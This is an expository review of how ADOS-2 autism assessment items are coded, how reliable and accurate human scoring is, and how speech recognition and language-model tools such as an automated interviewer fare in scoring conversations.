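For conversation (A8), the examiner judges whether the child builds on what she says. Fluent conversation, coded 0, includes at least four linked steps: the examiner speaks, the child comments, the examiner responds, and the child responds to that. In an invented example, the examiner says her dog hates rain. A boy replies, "Mine hides under the stairs. Does yours bark at thunder?" She says it barks only at the radio, and he says, "Ours does that with the doorbell." Both of his replies build on what she said and give her something to respond to.

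A second boy says, "Mine hates it too," and when she asks what his dog does, "It hides." His answers are relevant and give her a little to respond to, but he elaborates less than other children at his language level would, so he might get a 1. A third says, "Dogs have 42 teeth. Cats have 30," and goes on to other animals whatever she says. He offers plenty of information but follows his own train of thought, which points to a 2. The examiner gives a 3 when very little of the child's speech is meant to communicate, even if he talks a lot.

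A transcript shows who raised each subject and whether the next speaker took it up, but not a two-second hesitation, an interruption or a nod that invites the examiner to continue. Jiang and colleagues describe a case in which a language model's assessment of the transcript was that a child was absorbed in his own world and not taking part in a two-way conversation, while the clinician had judged the opposite.

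Descriptive gestures (A9) include hand movements that show the shape of an object or how someone would use it. Module 4 adds emphatic or emotional gestures (A10), such as throwing up both hands in exasperation. A transcript may record the words "it was this big" but not whether the speaker held out their hands. In the anorexia study, 59% of autistic participants and 42% of those with anorexia scored above 0 for descriptive gestures. For emphatic gestures, the figures were 73% and 52%.

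### Social items that depend partly on talk

A social overture is an attempt to start an interaction, such as asking a question or holding up a toy for the examiner to see. Item B7 rates the quality of these attempts, not their number. Clear overtures that suit the moment get a 0. A child who approaches the examiner only to get something, or only to talk about a favourite subject, may get a 1, and one whose overtures are often out of place gets a 2. Making more overtures of the same kind, such as asking ten questions about the model number of the examiner's watch, would not lower the code.

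Social response (B9) covers how the child reacts when the examiner starts an interaction. The examiner expects reactions to vary with the situation, so a child who says "That's nice" to both good and bad news would score above 0. Consistently negative responses also score at least 1.

For reciprocal social communication (B10), the examiner rates how often she and the child interact socially, with or without words, and in how many parts of the session. She does not rate the child's social skill or count non-social talk. A boy who speaks for most of the hour can therefore get a 2 if he mainly asks about objects, answers questions and repeats phrases.

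Rapport (B11) is the examiner's judgement of how comfortable the interaction was, taking into account how much she had to change her own behaviour to keep it going. A transcript contains some indirect evidence of this, because it may show her dropping subjects and simplifying questions, but it does not record whether a silence was comfortable or awkward.

Restricted interests (D4) covers excessive interest in unusual or very specific topics or objects, as well as repetitive behaviour. The boy in the earlier worked case kept talking about lifts, so a transcript contains plenty of evidence of his interest. Another child might never mention lifts but spend the break opening and closing a cupboard door, which a transcript would not record.

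### How much of the session counts

Examiners combine evidence differently depending on the item. For A4, they consider how often odd phrases occur. For A7, they credit the best account, so one good story anywhere in the hour can earn a 0. For A8, they consider every opportunity for conversation, not just the most successful, and for B11, they judge the meeting as a whole.

In an invented session, a girl tells the ferry story well, gives short lectures on trains for most of the hour and uses a few odd phrases. She could get a 0 for reporting events, a 2 for conversation and a 1 for stereotyped language.

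Researchers who score only a ten-minute excerpt may therefore miss the ferry story and code A7 too high. They may also hear only one of the odd phrases and code A4 too low. Averaging the scores of many short excerpts would not solve the problem, because every excerpt without a good story would raise the girl's average A7 code.

### What words, sound and sight each reveal

The table lists the 14 items in the Module 3 total and the evidence for each, based on what examiners look for.

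| Item | From words | From sound | From sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of events (A7) | Nearly everything | Little more | Little more |
| Conversation (A8) | Relevance, elaboration, who leads | Hesitations, interruptions, tone | Nods and looks that keep the talk going |
| Social overtures (B7) | Questions and comments | Tone | Showing or handing over objects |
| Social response (B9) | Spoken replies | Delay, tone | Smiles, nods, turning away |
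| Reciprocal communication (B10) | Spoken exchanges | Laughter | Unspoken exchanges |
| Rapport (B11) | One-sided talk, changes of subject | Awkward pauses | Ease or discomfort |
| Shared enjoyment (B4) | Stated pleasure | Laughter, tone | Whether the pleasure is directed at the examiner |
| Unusual eye contact | – | – | Only from sight |
| Facial expressions | – | – | Only from sight |
| Descriptive gestures (A9) | – | – | Only from sight |
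| Stereotyped language (A4) | Odd or repeated wording | Fixed or borrowed intonation | – |
| Restricted interests (D4) | Topics the person returns to | Little more | Interest in objects, repetitive acts |
| Unusual sensory interest | An occasional remark | – | Nearly everything |
| Hand mannerisms | – | – | Only from sight |

Researchers disagree about which ADOS-2 items can be scored from language. Jiang and colleagues chose eight items for machine scoring and described the other six as purely non-verbal. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?*, also chose eight. Both lists include A4, A7, A8, B7, B9, B10 and B11. Jiang and colleagues also included shared enjoyment (B4). Lin and colleagues judged that scoring B4 requires seeing the child, and included restricted interests (D4) instead.

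Lin and colleagues' choice is easier to defend. A child can laugh throughout an activity and still get a 2 for shared enjoyment if none of the pleasure is directed at the examiner, and someone reading a transcript would struggle to tell whether it was. A favourite topic is usually clear from the words. But any fixed list is a simplification, since most of these items depend on several kinds of evidence. Even if both studies report an average over "eight speech-based items", they are not averaging over the same behaviours.

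The eight items Lin and colleagues chose can contribute at most 16 of the 28 points in the Module 3 total. The other six can contribute 12, so a child could score 0 on all eight and still exceed the autism cutoff of 9. Such a profile is unlikely, because the scores tend to rise and fall together. *Subdimensions of social‐communication behavior in autism* analysed 1,363 Module 3 assessments and found a correlation of 0.92 between two underlying dimensions. One consisted of eye contact, facial expressions, gestures and shared enjoyment, and the other of conversation, reciprocal communication, rapport and social response. A program might therefore estimate the other six scores from a child's talk, but it would be most likely to misjudge children whose speech and nonverbal behaviour don't match, such as one who converses well but never looks at the examiner.

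### Which signs go with a diagnosis

A tool that analyses only conversation is more useful if the signs that best distinguish autism are audible. In March 2025, Jack Stanley and colleagues reported in *Cell* that clinicians' diagnoses were linked more to repetitive behaviour, special interests and unusual perception than to social difficulties. According to Psychiatric News (2025), they analysed 4,272 records of 1,080 people, with an average age of seven, who were assessed at an autism clinic in Montreal. Of those people, 429 were diagnosed with autism.

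The records were reports that clinicians had written about the people they saw, not recordings or transcripts of those people's speech. Mila's *Using LLMs to better understand autism diagnosis* explains that the team took a language model trained on general text, trained it further on the reports, and added a component that highlighted the sentences most indicative of autism. These sentences closely matched the DSM criteria for repetitive behaviour and sensory reactions but did not overlap with the social criteria. The word "flapping" appeared about 21 times more often in reports on people who received a diagnosis than in reports on those who did not.

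McGill University's *AI analysis challenges autism diagnosis criteria* (2025) describes the social criteria as "not highly specific" because they were not much more common in the reports of diagnosed children than in those of children clinicians judged not autistic. This does not mean that autistic children have no social difficulties. Every child at the clinic was there for an autism assessment, and many probably had social problems. IVADO's *Autism* (2026) gives the example of a child with severe ADHD whose impulsiveness drives other children away.

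The study's word counts reflect clinicians' ideas of autism as well as children's behaviour. The clinicians wrote freely in French, with no instruction to follow the DSM, and had not yet made the diagnosis, but a clinician who already suspects autism may watch for flapping and be more likely to write it down. The counts also come from a single clinic. Danilo Bzdok, the senior author, told IVADO that clinicians "must continue following the official criteria".

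If the finding holds elsewhere, tools that analyze only conversation would miss many strong signs of autism, such as hand flapping and covering the ears, which make no sound. IVADO also reports that 20% of autistic children had an intense interest in letters and numbers by 30 months of age, compared with 3% of non-autistic children, but by the time a child is old enough for Module 3, only a parent could describe that early interest. The main signs that conversation can reveal are repetitive speech and special interests, which correspond to ADOS-2 items A4 and D4. A program that omits D4 therefore loses one of the few strong signs it could have detected.

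Findings from studies of ADOS-2 scores are more mixed. In *Subdimensions*, repetitive behaviour was again the best predictor of a diagnosis, although the clinicians had the ADOS-2 results when they made the diagnoses. Conversation and reciprocal communication also helped to predict a diagnosis, but rapport and social response did not when the other items were taken into account.

By contrast, *Phenotypic differences between female and male individuals with suspicion of autism* found that social items distinguished autism best. Of the repetitive-behaviour items, only the two about speech, A2 and A4, helped. The researchers suggest that the session may be too short for much other repetitive behaviour to appear, whereas the Montreal reports could also draw on referral information.

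This is more encouraging for speech tools, but the most useful social items may not be audible. *Identifying predictive features of autism spectrum disorders in a clinical sample* used machine learning to find the five Module 4 items that best identified autism in adolescents and adults. Three were descriptive gestures, eye contact and facial expressions.

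## How reliable and accurate human ADOS-2 scoring is

Researchers train and test most scoring programs on codes from human examiners, so errors in those codes carry over into the results. If two examiners code the same session differently, a program that matches one of them perfectly will disagree with the other. Agreement between examiners is therefore the fairest benchmark for a program. A program that reproduces ADOS-2 totals is also unlikely to identify autism better than the totals do.

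### Calculating weighted kappa

In this invented example, two examiners have coded conversation (A8) for the same 100 children and converted every 3 to a 2.

| | Examiner B: 0 | Examiner B: 1 | Examiner B: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A: 0 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| Examiner A: 1 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 40 |
| Examiner A: 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The examiners agree on 64 children. Their codes would match for 36% of children by chance, so unweighted kappa is (0.64 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.44. This calculation treats all disagreements alike.

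Quadratic weighted kappa uses the square of each disagreement. A one-point difference carries a penalty of 1 and a two-point difference a penalty of 4:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

Here 32 children have codes one point apart and four have codes two points apart, so the observed penalty is 32 + (4 × 4) = 48. The number of children expected in a cell by chance is its row total times its column total, divided by 100. For example, 16 children (40 × 40 / 100) would be expected to get a 0 from examiner A and a 1 from examiner B. Across the whole table, 48 children would be expected to have codes one point apart and 16 to have codes two points apart, for a penalty of 48 + (16 × 4) = 112. Weighted kappa is 1 − 48/112, or 0.57.

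If the examiners had still disagreed on 36 children but never by more than one point, and each had given the same number of 0s, 1s and 2s as in the table, weighted kappa would rise to 0.68 and unweighted kappa would stay at 0.44. Some researchers instead use linear weights, which count a two-point difference only twice as much as a one-point difference. Linear weights give a kappa of 0.50 for the table above, so two papers can report different "weighted kappas" for identical codes.

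Zander, Willfors and colleagues (2015), in *The objectivity of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS)*, use common labels for agreement coefficients such as kappa: poor below 0.40, fair from 0.40 to 0.59, good from 0.60 to 0.74 and excellent from 0.75. These labels are conventions, and raters with a "good" kappa still often disagree about individual children.

### The intraclass correlation

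For domain scores and totals, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people assessed:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from raters and error)

If the variance between people is 20 and raters and error add 5, the ICC is 20/25, or 0.80. If the same examiners assess a more similar group, with a variance of only 5, the ICC falls to 5/10, or 0.50, although the examiners are just as careful. A study that mixes clearly autistic children with typically developing ones will therefore tend to report a higher ICC than a clinic would find among borderline cases.

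The ICC also depends on whether it is calculated for one rater's scores or for the average of several raters' scores. The average is more reliable because some of the raters' errors cancel out.

### Research examiners and ordinary clinicians

Examiners who want to use the ADOS-2 in research must qualify as "research reliable" by giving exactly the same code as a certified trainer on at least 80% of items, on several occasions. In Module 3, which has 29 items, an examiner can differ from the trainer on five and still pass. The training centre at the University of California, San Francisco advises research teams to have a second person score about one in five to ten sessions, because even skilled clinicians "drift" if they rarely compare their codes with anyone else's.

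Most ADOS-2 examiners work in clinics and have less training. Zander and colleagues recruited 15 clinicians from 13 Swedish sites, where basic training is a two-and-a-half-day workshop with no formal check of reliability. Three of the 15 were certified trainers. Five clinicians coded each of 40 video recordings, ten from each of Modules 1 to 4.

The table compares their results with those of research-trained examiners. The research figure for items comes from *The Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, Module 4*, and the others come from Zander and colleagues' summary of the 2000 study and the ADOS-2 manual. The twelve examiners who produced the data for that study and the manual met every week to compare codes.

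| Level | Research-trained examiners | Swedish clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Module 4 items, exact agreement | Over 80% on every item | Median 59.5% |
| Social Affect score | 0.92 (Module 3) | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Restricted and Repetitive Behaviour score | 0.91 (Module 3) | 0.45 to 0.90 |
| Algorithm total | 0.94 (Module 3) | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| Classification, exact agreement | 81% to 93% | 64% to 82% |

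Zander and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the clinicians agreed about as well as research examiners on items and totals. They also conclude that the clinicians agreed less well on classification. The clinicians' median coefficient for Module 4 items was 0.75, but this is not equivalent to the median weighted kappa of about 0.60 in the 2000 study. The Swedish coefficient resembles an ICC for the average of several raters. If it describes the average of all five, a value of 0.75 corresponds to roughly 0.38 for one clinician, and most patients see only one examiner. Exact agreement does not have this problem, and it was clearly lower among the Swedish clinicians.

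The clinicians' agreement on whether a person was on the autism spectrum was modest once corrected for chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.19 to 0.55 across the modules. The clinicians agreed most often about people diagnosed with autistic disorder, and less often about people with a milder diagnosis and non-autistic people, most of whom had ADHD. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten recordings per module.

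Some of the research figures come from easier cases. In the ADOS-2 manual, examiners agreed on 92% of Module 3 classifications, but 46 of the 47 people in that sample had autism and the other was on the autism spectrum. Stronger evidence comes from a study by Bastiaansen and colleagues, which Zander's team also describes. Five research-reliable psychologists coded Module 4 sessions with 93 adults who were autistic, had schizophrenia or psychopathy, or were typically developing. Pairs of psychologists reached a kappa of 0.73 for classification, so well-trained examiners who meet regularly can agree even on a difficult mix of people. Training does not guarantee such agreement. *Adapting and validating the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule Version 2* reports that clinicians using a version for deaf children reached a kappa of only 0.46 on Module 3 comparison scores.

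### Why totals agree better than items

Two examiners can disagree on individual items and still reach the same total. For example, one may give a child a point more for conversation and a point less for rapport than the other would. In the Swedish study, the coefficient for the least reliable Module 3 item was 0.30, while the coefficients for the totals were all at least 0.85.

Errors in the same direction add up. If an examiner regularly gives a 0 to behaviour that others would code as 1, her totals will be too low, and a program trained on her codes will learn to score too low as well.

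Adding items together helps classification much less than it helps totals, because a one-point difference near a cutoff can change the classification, as it did for the boy who talked about lifts. This is how the Swedish clinicians could agree well on totals but poorly on who was on the spectrum. The same could happen with a program's scores.

Unreliable codes also limit how well a program can appear to perform. As Frazier, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of the Commonly Used and Newly-Developed Autism Measures*, explain, measurement error restricts how strongly one measure can correlate with another:

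highest expected correlation = √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If an examiner's scores have a reliability of 0.60, even an error-free measure of the behaviour should correlate with them at no more than √0.60, or about 0.77. A program could exceed that figure by learning the examiner's own scoring habits, but that wouldn't make it any better at measuring the child's behaviour.

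### Repetitive behaviour is less stable

Two examiners can agree on how to score a session even if the person did not behave as they usually do. Researchers have to repeat the assessment to find out how much scores change between sessions.

Chojnicka and Pisula (2017) measured both inter-rater and test-retest reliability in *Adaptation and Validation of the ADOS-2, Polish Version*. Two research-reliable examiners independently rated each of 401 participants, and almost half came back for a second assessment. Those who took Modules 3 and 4 returned after an average of six months. The figures are intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs).

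| Score | Two examiners, same session | Two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Module 3, Social Affect | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Module 3, Restricted and Repetitive Behaviour | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Module 3, total | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Module 4, Social Affect | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Module 4, Restricted and Repetitive Behaviour | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Module 4, total | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The examiners agreed almost perfectly on the repetitive behaviour in a given session, but the amount differed between sessions. In Module 2, for children aged five and over, the ICC between sessions was only 0.41. Chojnicka and Pisula suggest that an hour may be too short for some of these behaviours to appear, and that therapy between sessions may have changed others. The totals were more stable because most of their points come from social items.

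An early German study, *Diagnostische Beobachtungsskala für Autistische Störungen (ADOS)*, shows a similar gap for classification, with a weighted kappa of 1.00 between raters and 0.62 between sessions. Even if a program coded every recording without error, its classifications would still vary between sessions because the behaviour recorded would differ. Scoring several sessions would reduce the effect of this variation more than improving the program would.

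Another weakness of the repetitive-behaviour score is its low internal consistency, which means that its items do not rise and fall together closely. Internal consistency is close to 1 when children who score high on one item also score high on the others, and many researchers look for at least 0.70. In *Capturing change in restricted and repetitive behaviour in preschoolers with ASD*, Raji, Kitzerow-Cleven and colleagues (2025) studied 134 autistic children aged two to five and found values of 0.21 in Module 1, 0.19 in Module 2 and 0.54 in Module 3.

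Consistency can be low even when examiners code well, because the score combines four or five quite different behaviours, such as flapping hands, sniffing toys and repeating phrases, and a child may do one without the others. All the children were autistic, so they differed less from one another, which also lowers consistency. In the Polish sample, which included non-autistic people, consistency was between 0.64 and 0.79. But when Raji and colleagues had a second rater code a tenth of the assessments, the ICC was only 0.47, so the examiners' coding was a problem too.

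Parents in the same study completed a 43-item questionnaire on repetitive behaviour. Its internal consistency was 0.94, and it detected reliable change in more children than the ADOS-2 did. The correlation between the two scores was 0.01 at the start of the study. Parents see their children across many days and places, while the ADOS-2 score depends on a few items from one session. For a therapy trial aimed at repetitive behaviour, the ADOS-2 score would be a poor score for a program to reproduce.

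### Sensitivity and specificity

Researchers also compare ADOS-2 classifications with clinical diagnoses, because examiners can agree with each other and still be wrong. Meta-analyses that combine these studies report similar figures for sensitivity but different figures for specificity.

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Clinical Utility of the ADOS-2* (Lebersfeld and Swanson, 2021) combined 22 studies of children and reported a sensitivity of 89% to 92% and a specificity of 81% to 85%. Lebersfeld and Swanson also found a significant risk of bias in how the studies selected patients and established diagnoses. *Autism diagnosis in children and adolescents* (Fulceri, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of several instruments and reported a sensitivity of 90% for the ADOS-2 but a specificity of only 69%. At that rate, 31 of every 100 non-autistic children would score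 in the autism spectrum range. Fulceri and colleagues rated their certainty in the ADOS-2 evidence as moderate, higher than for any other tool they reviewed.

For preschoolers, *Latest clinical frontiers related to autism diagnostic strategies* gives a pooled sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 80%. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found that the original ADOS was the preschool tool least likely to miss autistic children, but warned that the studies had included too few children to be confident in the results.

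Accuracy also depends on the cutoff. Chojnicka and Pisula reported a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 81% for Module 3, and 92% and 74% for Module 4. They chose the cutoffs that worked best in their own sample, so those cutoffs would probably do less well in a new one. Their Module 4 cutoff was 6, two points below the revised cutoff of 8, which helps explain why so few autistic adults scored below it.

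### False positives and missed cases

Many validation studies leave out the people whom clinicians find hardest to diagnose. Chojnicka and Pisula avoided including people with ADHD, anxiety disorders or depression, following the example of the ADOS-2 manual. Most of their participants with non-autistic conditions had an intellectual disability or a speech and language disorder, and another 130 participants were typically developing. Hus and Lord tested the revised Module 4 algorithm on a more difficult sample. Of the 90 non-autistic cases, 30% had a mood or anxiety disorder as their main diagnosis, 26% had intellectual disability and 14% had a behavioural disorder such as ADHD. Sensitivity and specificity still exceeded 80%, but the researchers had excluded anyone with active psychosis.

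Results are worse in psychiatric clinics. *Module-specific diagnostic accuracy of ADOS-2 in real-world clinical referral populations* (Kılıncel, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of people referred for assessment. The table shows three of them. The counts for the Danish clinic are approximate because they come from percentages.

| People assessed | Module | Autistic people missed | Non-autistic people flagged |
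|---|---|---|---|
| Child psychiatry outpatients, Canada | 3 and 4 | 3 of 44 | 17 of 40 |
| Adults at an autism clinic, Denmark | 4 | 47 of 226 | 33 of 105 |
| Adults with autism or schizophrenia, Japan | 4 | 13 of 50 | 21 of 40 |

In the Japanese study, more than half of the adults with schizophrenia scored in the autism range. Schizophrenia can flatten facial expression and disrupt conversation, and the ADOS-2 codes describe behaviour, whatever its cause, so the examiners may have coded these adults correctly. A better-trained examiner, or a program that coded them in the same way, would produce the same false positives.

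Kılıncel and colleagues also cite a study by Maddox and colleagues in which about 30% of adults with complex psychiatric conditions wrongly met the Module 4 threshold. In a small study of child psychiatric inpatients, specificity was 57% for Module 3 and 60% for Module 4. Both groups included people with various conditions, so these figures do not show how often ADHD or anxiety alone leads to a false positive. The most direct evidence on anxiety is a study by Langmann and colleagues, summarised by Kim, Oh and colleagues (2022) in *Diagnostic validity of Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, second edition (K-ADOS-2)*. In older adults and in people with high cognitive and verbal ability, Module 4 was poor at distinguishing autism from other conditions, including anxiety, compulsive and personality disorders.

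Kılıncel and colleagues' pooled specificity of 74% is hard to interpret because their pooled table covers 3,021 people, but the counts it is based on add up to only 535. The individual studies are more useful, particularly where the published counts match the percentages, as they do for the Canadian and Japanese samples.

In the Danish and Japanese samples, the ADOS-2 missed between a fifth and a quarter of the autistic adults. Someone who has spent years learning to hold eye contact and ask polite questions may do both for an hour with an examiner. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence that an articulate adult is not autistic than the 90% sensitivity from studies of children suggests.

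Intellectual disability also makes ADOS-2 results harder to interpret. Thurman, Nunnally and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term and Long-term Stability of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2)*, assessed 76 people with Down syndrome and 90 with fragile X syndrome, all with an intellectual disability, three times each. The second and third visits took place about one month and two years after the first. Some participants' classifications changed between visits, more often in the Down syndrome group. Participants whose classifications changed had lower comparison scores and better language than those consistently classified as autistic.

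By contrast, Thurman and colleagues describe a study of 608 autistic people in which fewer than 10% changed classification over two to eight months. Many autistic people score so far above the cutoff that a change of a point or two wouldn't alter their classification, though it could for someone with an intellectual disability who scores near the cutoff.

### When the diagnosis depends on the score

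All these accuracy figures come from comparing ADOS-2 results with clinical diagnoses. Often the clinician had already seen the ADOS-2 result when making the diagnosis, so the diagnosis was not an independent check. Kılıncel and colleagues call this incorporation bias.

Suppose the ADOS-2 and a clinician working independently would agree on 80 of 100 children. If the clinician sees the ADOS-2 results first and changes their diagnosis to match for ten of the other 20, agreement rises to 90%, even though the ADOS-2 is no more accurate.

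Kim and colleagues studied 2,158 people in South Korea and reported a sensitivity of 85% to 100% and a specificity of 80% to 97%, depending on the module and the person's age or language. Two psychiatrists made the diagnoses using all the test results, including the ADOS-2 scores, which the researchers list as a limitation. The researchers also recruited some participants through posters, daycare centres and online parenting groups, so the non-autistic group probably included many people who were easy to tell apart from autistic patients.

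Golden, Sideridis and colleagues (2026) reported even better figures in *Sensitivity and Specificity of Common Autism Diagnostic Instruments for Early School-Aged Children*, with a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 97.5%. They assessed 213 children aged five to seven in Boston, all of whom had been diagnosed with autism as toddlers. A research psychologist then reviewed the ADOS-2, the parent interview (the ADI-R) and the other tests, and decided whether each child still met the criteria.

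Based on calculations from the published percentages, the ADOS-2 and the interview agreed for 162 of the 210 children who had both assessments, and the psychologist's diagnosis matched them every time. In the other 48 cases, the diagnosis matched the ADOS-2 41 times. The data don't show whether the ADOS-2 was usually right in those cases or whether seeing its result influenced the psychologist's diagnosis.

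One remedy is to have a second clinician diagnose each person without seeing the ADOS-2 result, but that clinician would have less information and might make more mistakes, which could make the ADOS-2 look less accurate than it is. Diagnoses can also change for reasons unrelated to the instrument. Thurman and colleagues describe a study that followed 155 people from age 2 to 25, in which about 18% gained or lost an autism diagnosis. Among those with a verbal IQ below 70, half of the changes reflected a new judgement about whether intellectual disability alone explained the person's behaviour, and were not driven by ADOS scores.

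Tests of speech programs can be circular in the same way. If researchers train a program on ADOS-2 recordings and test it against diagnoses that relied on the ADOS-2, its accuracy partly measures how well it reproduces the examiner's impression.

### What observation adds to parents' accounts

The argument for the ADOS-2 is that a trained observer notices things that parents do not report. The ADI-R, a parent interview, mainly covers the child's behaviour at age four or five, and a parent may not know which behaviours are unusual for that age. An ADOS-2 examiner records how the person behaves now, in situations that can be compared across hundreds of people. Fulceri and colleagues put the ADI-R's sensitivity at only 60% and its specificity at 84%.

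The ADOS-2 and ADI-R often disagree. In the Polish study, the kappa between their classifications was 0.55 for Module 3 and 0.40 for Module 4. This disagreement is not a fault, because the instruments are meant to measure different things, and a second source of information is most useful when it adds to the first. *Predicting diagnostic outcome in adult autism spectrum disorder* cites a study by Risi and colleagues, who concluded that the ADOS and the ADI-R together make an objective and consistent contribution to diagnosis.

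The Boston results suggest that the ADOS-2 and the parent interview can correct each other's errors. Of the 131 children whom the psychologist diagnosed as autistic, the interview missed 28 and the ADOS-2 missed five, but each identified all the children the other missed. The interview also wrongly flagged 13 non-autistic children, and the ADOS-2 wrongly flagged two others. These figures probably look better than they should, because the psychologist had both results when making the diagnoses. Still, a clinician using only the parent interview would have had no test result pointing to autism in the 28 children it missed.

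Adding parents' accounts to the observation can also improve accuracy, although the gain may be small. Medda, Cholemkery and Freitag (2018), in *Sensitivity and Specificity of the ADOS-2 Algorithm in a Large German Sample*, studied 826 patients, 155 of whom had other psychiatric or developmental disorders. Adding two questionnaires about social behaviour to the ADOS-2 slightly improved the classification of autism in Module 4.

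## Getting from a conversation to a transcript

Before a program can score a conversation, someone has to get the person talking, record the session, transcribe it and work out who said what. Information lost at one step can rarely be recovered later.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What often goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting behaviour | Questions and activities | Speech and behaviour | Habits that nothing in the session prompted |
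| Recording | The session | An audio file | Everything visual, and speech hidden by noise |
| Recognizing words | Audio | Text | Tone, hesitations, repetitions, unusual words |
| Separating speakers | Audio, sometimes with text | A speaker label for each stretch of talk | Overlapping talk |

### Eliciting unusual language

Examiners can code only what happens in the session. A person who uses no stereotyped language during it gets a 0 on item A4, even if they use it elsewhere. For example, someone who quotes film lines at home may not do so while describing a picture. A program scoring the recording would also give them a 0, however accurate the transcript.

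Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of unusual language a person produces depends on the speaking situation. Volden and Lord found that fluent autistic speakers used more idiosyncratic language as their sentences grew more complex. Luyster and colleagues found more unconventional language in stories and conversation than in sentence-level tasks.

Think-Plan-Ask, the automated interviewer that Hu and colleagues presented in May 2026, uses a language model to choose each question. The model identifies which of the ten kinds of unusual language have not yet appeared and what might prompt them, then picks one of six question types and writes the question. Some types are familiar, such as open-ended questions and questions about feelings. Another includes a small deliberate mistake. For example, if the person has said they went to Boston on Thursday, the interviewer might say, "So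 that was Tuesday?", to try to prompt a correction that echoes its words. A detector, also a language model, checks each reply for the ten kinds of language and passes the result back to the interviewer.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on 484 ADOS-2 scenes from 35 people. Their main measure was coverage:

coverage = annotated traits detected within 20 turns / all annotated traits

| Interviewer | Coverage |
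|---|---|
| Replay of the real clinical dialogue | 65.5% |
| Question type chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Best of six other planning methods | 78.4% |
| Think-Plan-Ask | 82.1% |

Think-Plan-Ask detected 16.6 percentage points more of the traits than the replay, but choosing question types at random gained 9.2 of those points. Planning explains at most the other 7.4.

The replay missed a third of the traits because the detector failed to recognize some of them and the test stopped after 20 turns. Every trait on the list had already appeared in front of a clinician, since annotators drew the list from those same conversations. A perfect detector given a replay of each full scene would therefore score 100%. Traits that the clinicians failed to prompt were never on the list, so the replay figure does not measure how many they missed.

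A replay also cannot adapt, since the real person's answers are fixed. The automated interviewer instead talked to simulated patients, which Hu and colleagues built from the same clinical recordings. For each reply, the simulator decides at random whether to include a trait:

- before the detector has found the trait, the probability is the real person's base rate, meaning how often they showed it in their own sessions
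- afterwards, the probability is close to zero

This rule does not depend on the question, although Hu and colleagues describe the simulated patient as sensitive to question type. A trait with a base rate of 10% has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 replies (1 − 0.9²⁰), whatever the interviewer asks. The question can still influence how the language model words the reply.

The rule also favours the simulation because real people repeat themselves, so a replay keeps finding the same tag, which adds nothing. A simulated patient largely stops using a trait once the detector has found it, which leaves more room for new ones. Open-ended questions produced a detectable trait in 22% of the automated interviewer's turns and 3% of the clinicians'. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to better timing, but patients who show traits more readily would also produce it. The same language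 model wrote the simulated replies and looked for traits in them, using the same definitions, which was probably easier than finding those traits in real speech.

The simulator passed checks on how often traits appeared and how similar its replies were in meaning to real ones, although the similarity score of 0.400 only just met the 0.40 threshold. Neither check tested whether real people respond to these types of question as the simulated people did.

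The study included no non-autistic patients and no trait-free scenes, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate. That rate matters because Think-Plan-Ask put a deliberate mistake into 43% of its questions, and many people who are not autistic would repeat a few of the interviewer's words when correcting a mistake. The usual ADOS-2 cutoffs also would not apply to such an interview.

Clinicians asked open-ended questions in 90% of their turns, partly because they also had to build rapport, complete the activities and watch nonverbal behaviour. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions "are not comparable". Their results are a reason to test varied questioning with real patients, including non-autistic ones, but not evidence that a machine brings out more than a clinician does.

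### Recording and recognizing words

Researchers usually measure transcription errors with the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words actually spoken

Suppose a child says, "I want want the red one," and the recognizer outputs, "I want the bread one." It has dropped one of the six words and replaced another, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%. Added words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%.

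The quality of the recording can matter as much as the speaker's age. The transcription tool *Autoscribe* found the boundaries between utterances 99% of the time in high-quality recordings of children and adolescents, but 86% of the time in noisier recordings of adults. Boundary errors distort any measure of pauses or turn length, even if every word is transcribed correctly. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports a word error rate of 18% for children aged three to five in one collection. For children recorded at home by head-mounted cameras, the rates ranged from 21% to 111% and were higher for younger children.

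ADOS-2 sessions take place in quieter rooms, but recognizers still make many more errors on the child's speech than on the examiner's. *Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for ASR on Child-Adult Conversations* (Ashvin, Lahiri and colleagues, 2024) reported a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points in autism diagnostic sessions. Two later studies used versions of Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer, and recordings of 180 children doing two interview activities from Module 3: *Large Language Models based ASR Error Correction for Child Conversations* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) and *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

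| Recognizer | Child's words | Examiner's words |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper without extra training (2025) | 55.2% | 27.7% |
| Whisper trained further on ADOS-2 recordings (2025) | 47.0% | 19.5% |
| Whisper trained to transcribe and label speakers together (2026) | 35.0% | 8.4% |

The 2026 figures also count words credited to the wrong speaker as errors, which on its own would make the improvement look smaller than it is. However, the 2025 test recordings came from a centre where most of the children had an autism diagnosis, and the 2026 recordings came from one where most did not, so some of the improvement may come from speech that was easier to transcribe.

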